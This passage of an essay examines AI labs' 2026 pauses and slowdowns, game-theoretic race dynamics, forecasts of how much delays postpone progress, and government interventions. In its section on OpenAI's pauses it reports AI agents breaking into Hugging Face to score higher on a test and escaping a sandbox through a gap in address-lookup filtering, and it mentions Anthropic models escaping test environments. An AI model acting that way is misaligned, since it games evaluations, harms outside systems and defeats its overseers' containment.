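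The human result is more useful for thinking about companies, though mainly as a reason to check whether they copy each other. After every round, the volunteers could see their rival's move and accumulated risk, but they couldn't talk or sign a contract. Companies can hide their progress and negotiate, and they answer to employees, investors and governments.

### Would they pause if everyone else did?

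At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange to motivate their model of two firms that might stop.

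One would expect both answers in a stag hunt. But giving them required no sacrifice, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause by everyone, if only because it could then cheat.

In June, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic did not pause alone because a lone laboratory would fall behind without making the world much safer. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he doubted the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead".

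In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar appeal in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

### OpenAI's pauses

By then OpenAI had already paused its own model training. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a breach in July forced the pause. The company's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

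On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules…* (Axios, August 2026) described the pause more narrowly, as a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI paused again on its own before any such agreement existed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of its most capable models.

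OpenAI paused frontier model training again after another escape. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an agent in a restricted test environment found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company abandoned that training run and planned a new one. Its frontier training now has no live internet access.

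These pauses disprove the literal claim that competition never lets a company stop. OpenAI stopped twice without a promise from Google or Anthropic to do the same. But a company that can't contain its own models has selfish reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits and further break-ins, so the pauses don't show that it would let itself fall behind competitors for the public's benefit.

The pauses also didn't interrupt OpenAI's current business. ChatGPT stayed online, and OpenAI launched a range of new products on 29 September, during the second pause. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, adds that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". An eleven-day pause evidently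 didn't deter investors, though a year-long pause might.

Anthropic also slowed some of its work, moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and suspending non-essential training, according to 北京商报. This looks like the copying in the experiment, where safe moves tended to follow safe moves. But Anthropic had also discovered that its models had escaped from test environments three times, so both companies may have been reacting to their own accidents.

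Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such steps were a good start but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions. For example, OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September, five days after it began and six days before it ended, so even a rival that wanted to pause too would have had little time to do so.

### What did Anthropic's delay achieve?

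Anthropic's delay later in the year is harder to explain as a reaction to an accident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first.

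Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be half of it.

But the delay probably did little to postpone dangerous AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the group's model for forecasting AI progress gives a median postponement of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The number is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, and the postponed model will benefit from any better methods the researchers find.

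If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic also gave up less by delaying than the comparison with its lead suggests. Giving up a few days of progress doesn't show that a company could withstand losing a year of it.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow down a loop in which each model helps to build a better one.

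Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would be delayed by 37 days with a 14-day wait and 126 days with a 60-day wait. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

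Both sets of estimates depend on one model of how AI progress speeds up, so they don't confirm each other. Still, they are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei had earlier hoped to gain. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing to 85.

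Amodei thinks competition can also encourage caution. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is market selection through hiring, and the employees' statement in July suggests that many employees do care about safety. But Amodei gives no figures, and the pressure probably works best for practices that cost a company less than losing good staff, while a long pause might cost far more.

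### What have governments done?

The American government made the year's most forceful intervention in June, when it ordered Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It acted under export controls, which are laws meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

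Anthropic's rivals might have gained from this, but the government soon restricted OpenAI too. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that the model had similar capabilities. Unlike a company, a government can hold back several competitors at once. It can also act quickly, although Fortune notes that officials did so with few rules and little transparency.

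However, the June order is weak evidence about stopping AGI. It kept customers from using finished models for less than three weeks, did not stop Anthropic from training new ones, and did not bind Chinese developers. The same government wanted American companies to stay ahead. In September President Trump promised not to "stifle" AI, and on the 29th OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord contains no commitment to slow down. Basu describes it as a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards but leaves the companies to police themselves.

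In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

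Shared warnings could give the signatories more similar views of the danger, which matters because a single optimistic developer can start a race. But the Paris Call gave OpenAI and Anthropic no assurance that Google, Meta or any Chinese company would hold back, and that is the assurance they need most if the game is a stag hunt.

### From a short pause to a lasting stop

A company can pause on its own for a few weeks without losing its place in the race. To stop for years, it would have to let its rivals overtake it or persuade them to stop as well. Nobody tried either in 2026. The year's events therefore refute the claim that no competitor can slow down at all, but they don't show whether one could stop for good, or whether all of them could stop together.

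In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. He also thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. This is compatible with what he said in January, since he could prefer a pause by everyone and still think it impossible to arrange.

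Lifland disagrees mainly about how much time safety research needs. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so they couldn't slow down for that long without being overtaken. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

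If Amodei is right that a year or two would be enough, American companies might gain most of that time by slowing down together and using up their lead. Any plan that leaves out China will run out of time if Lifland is right. The American and Chinese governments have taken one small step towards a plan that includes both countries, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Each side could use it to warn the other about accidents, but inspectors would still have to check whether either had stopped training.
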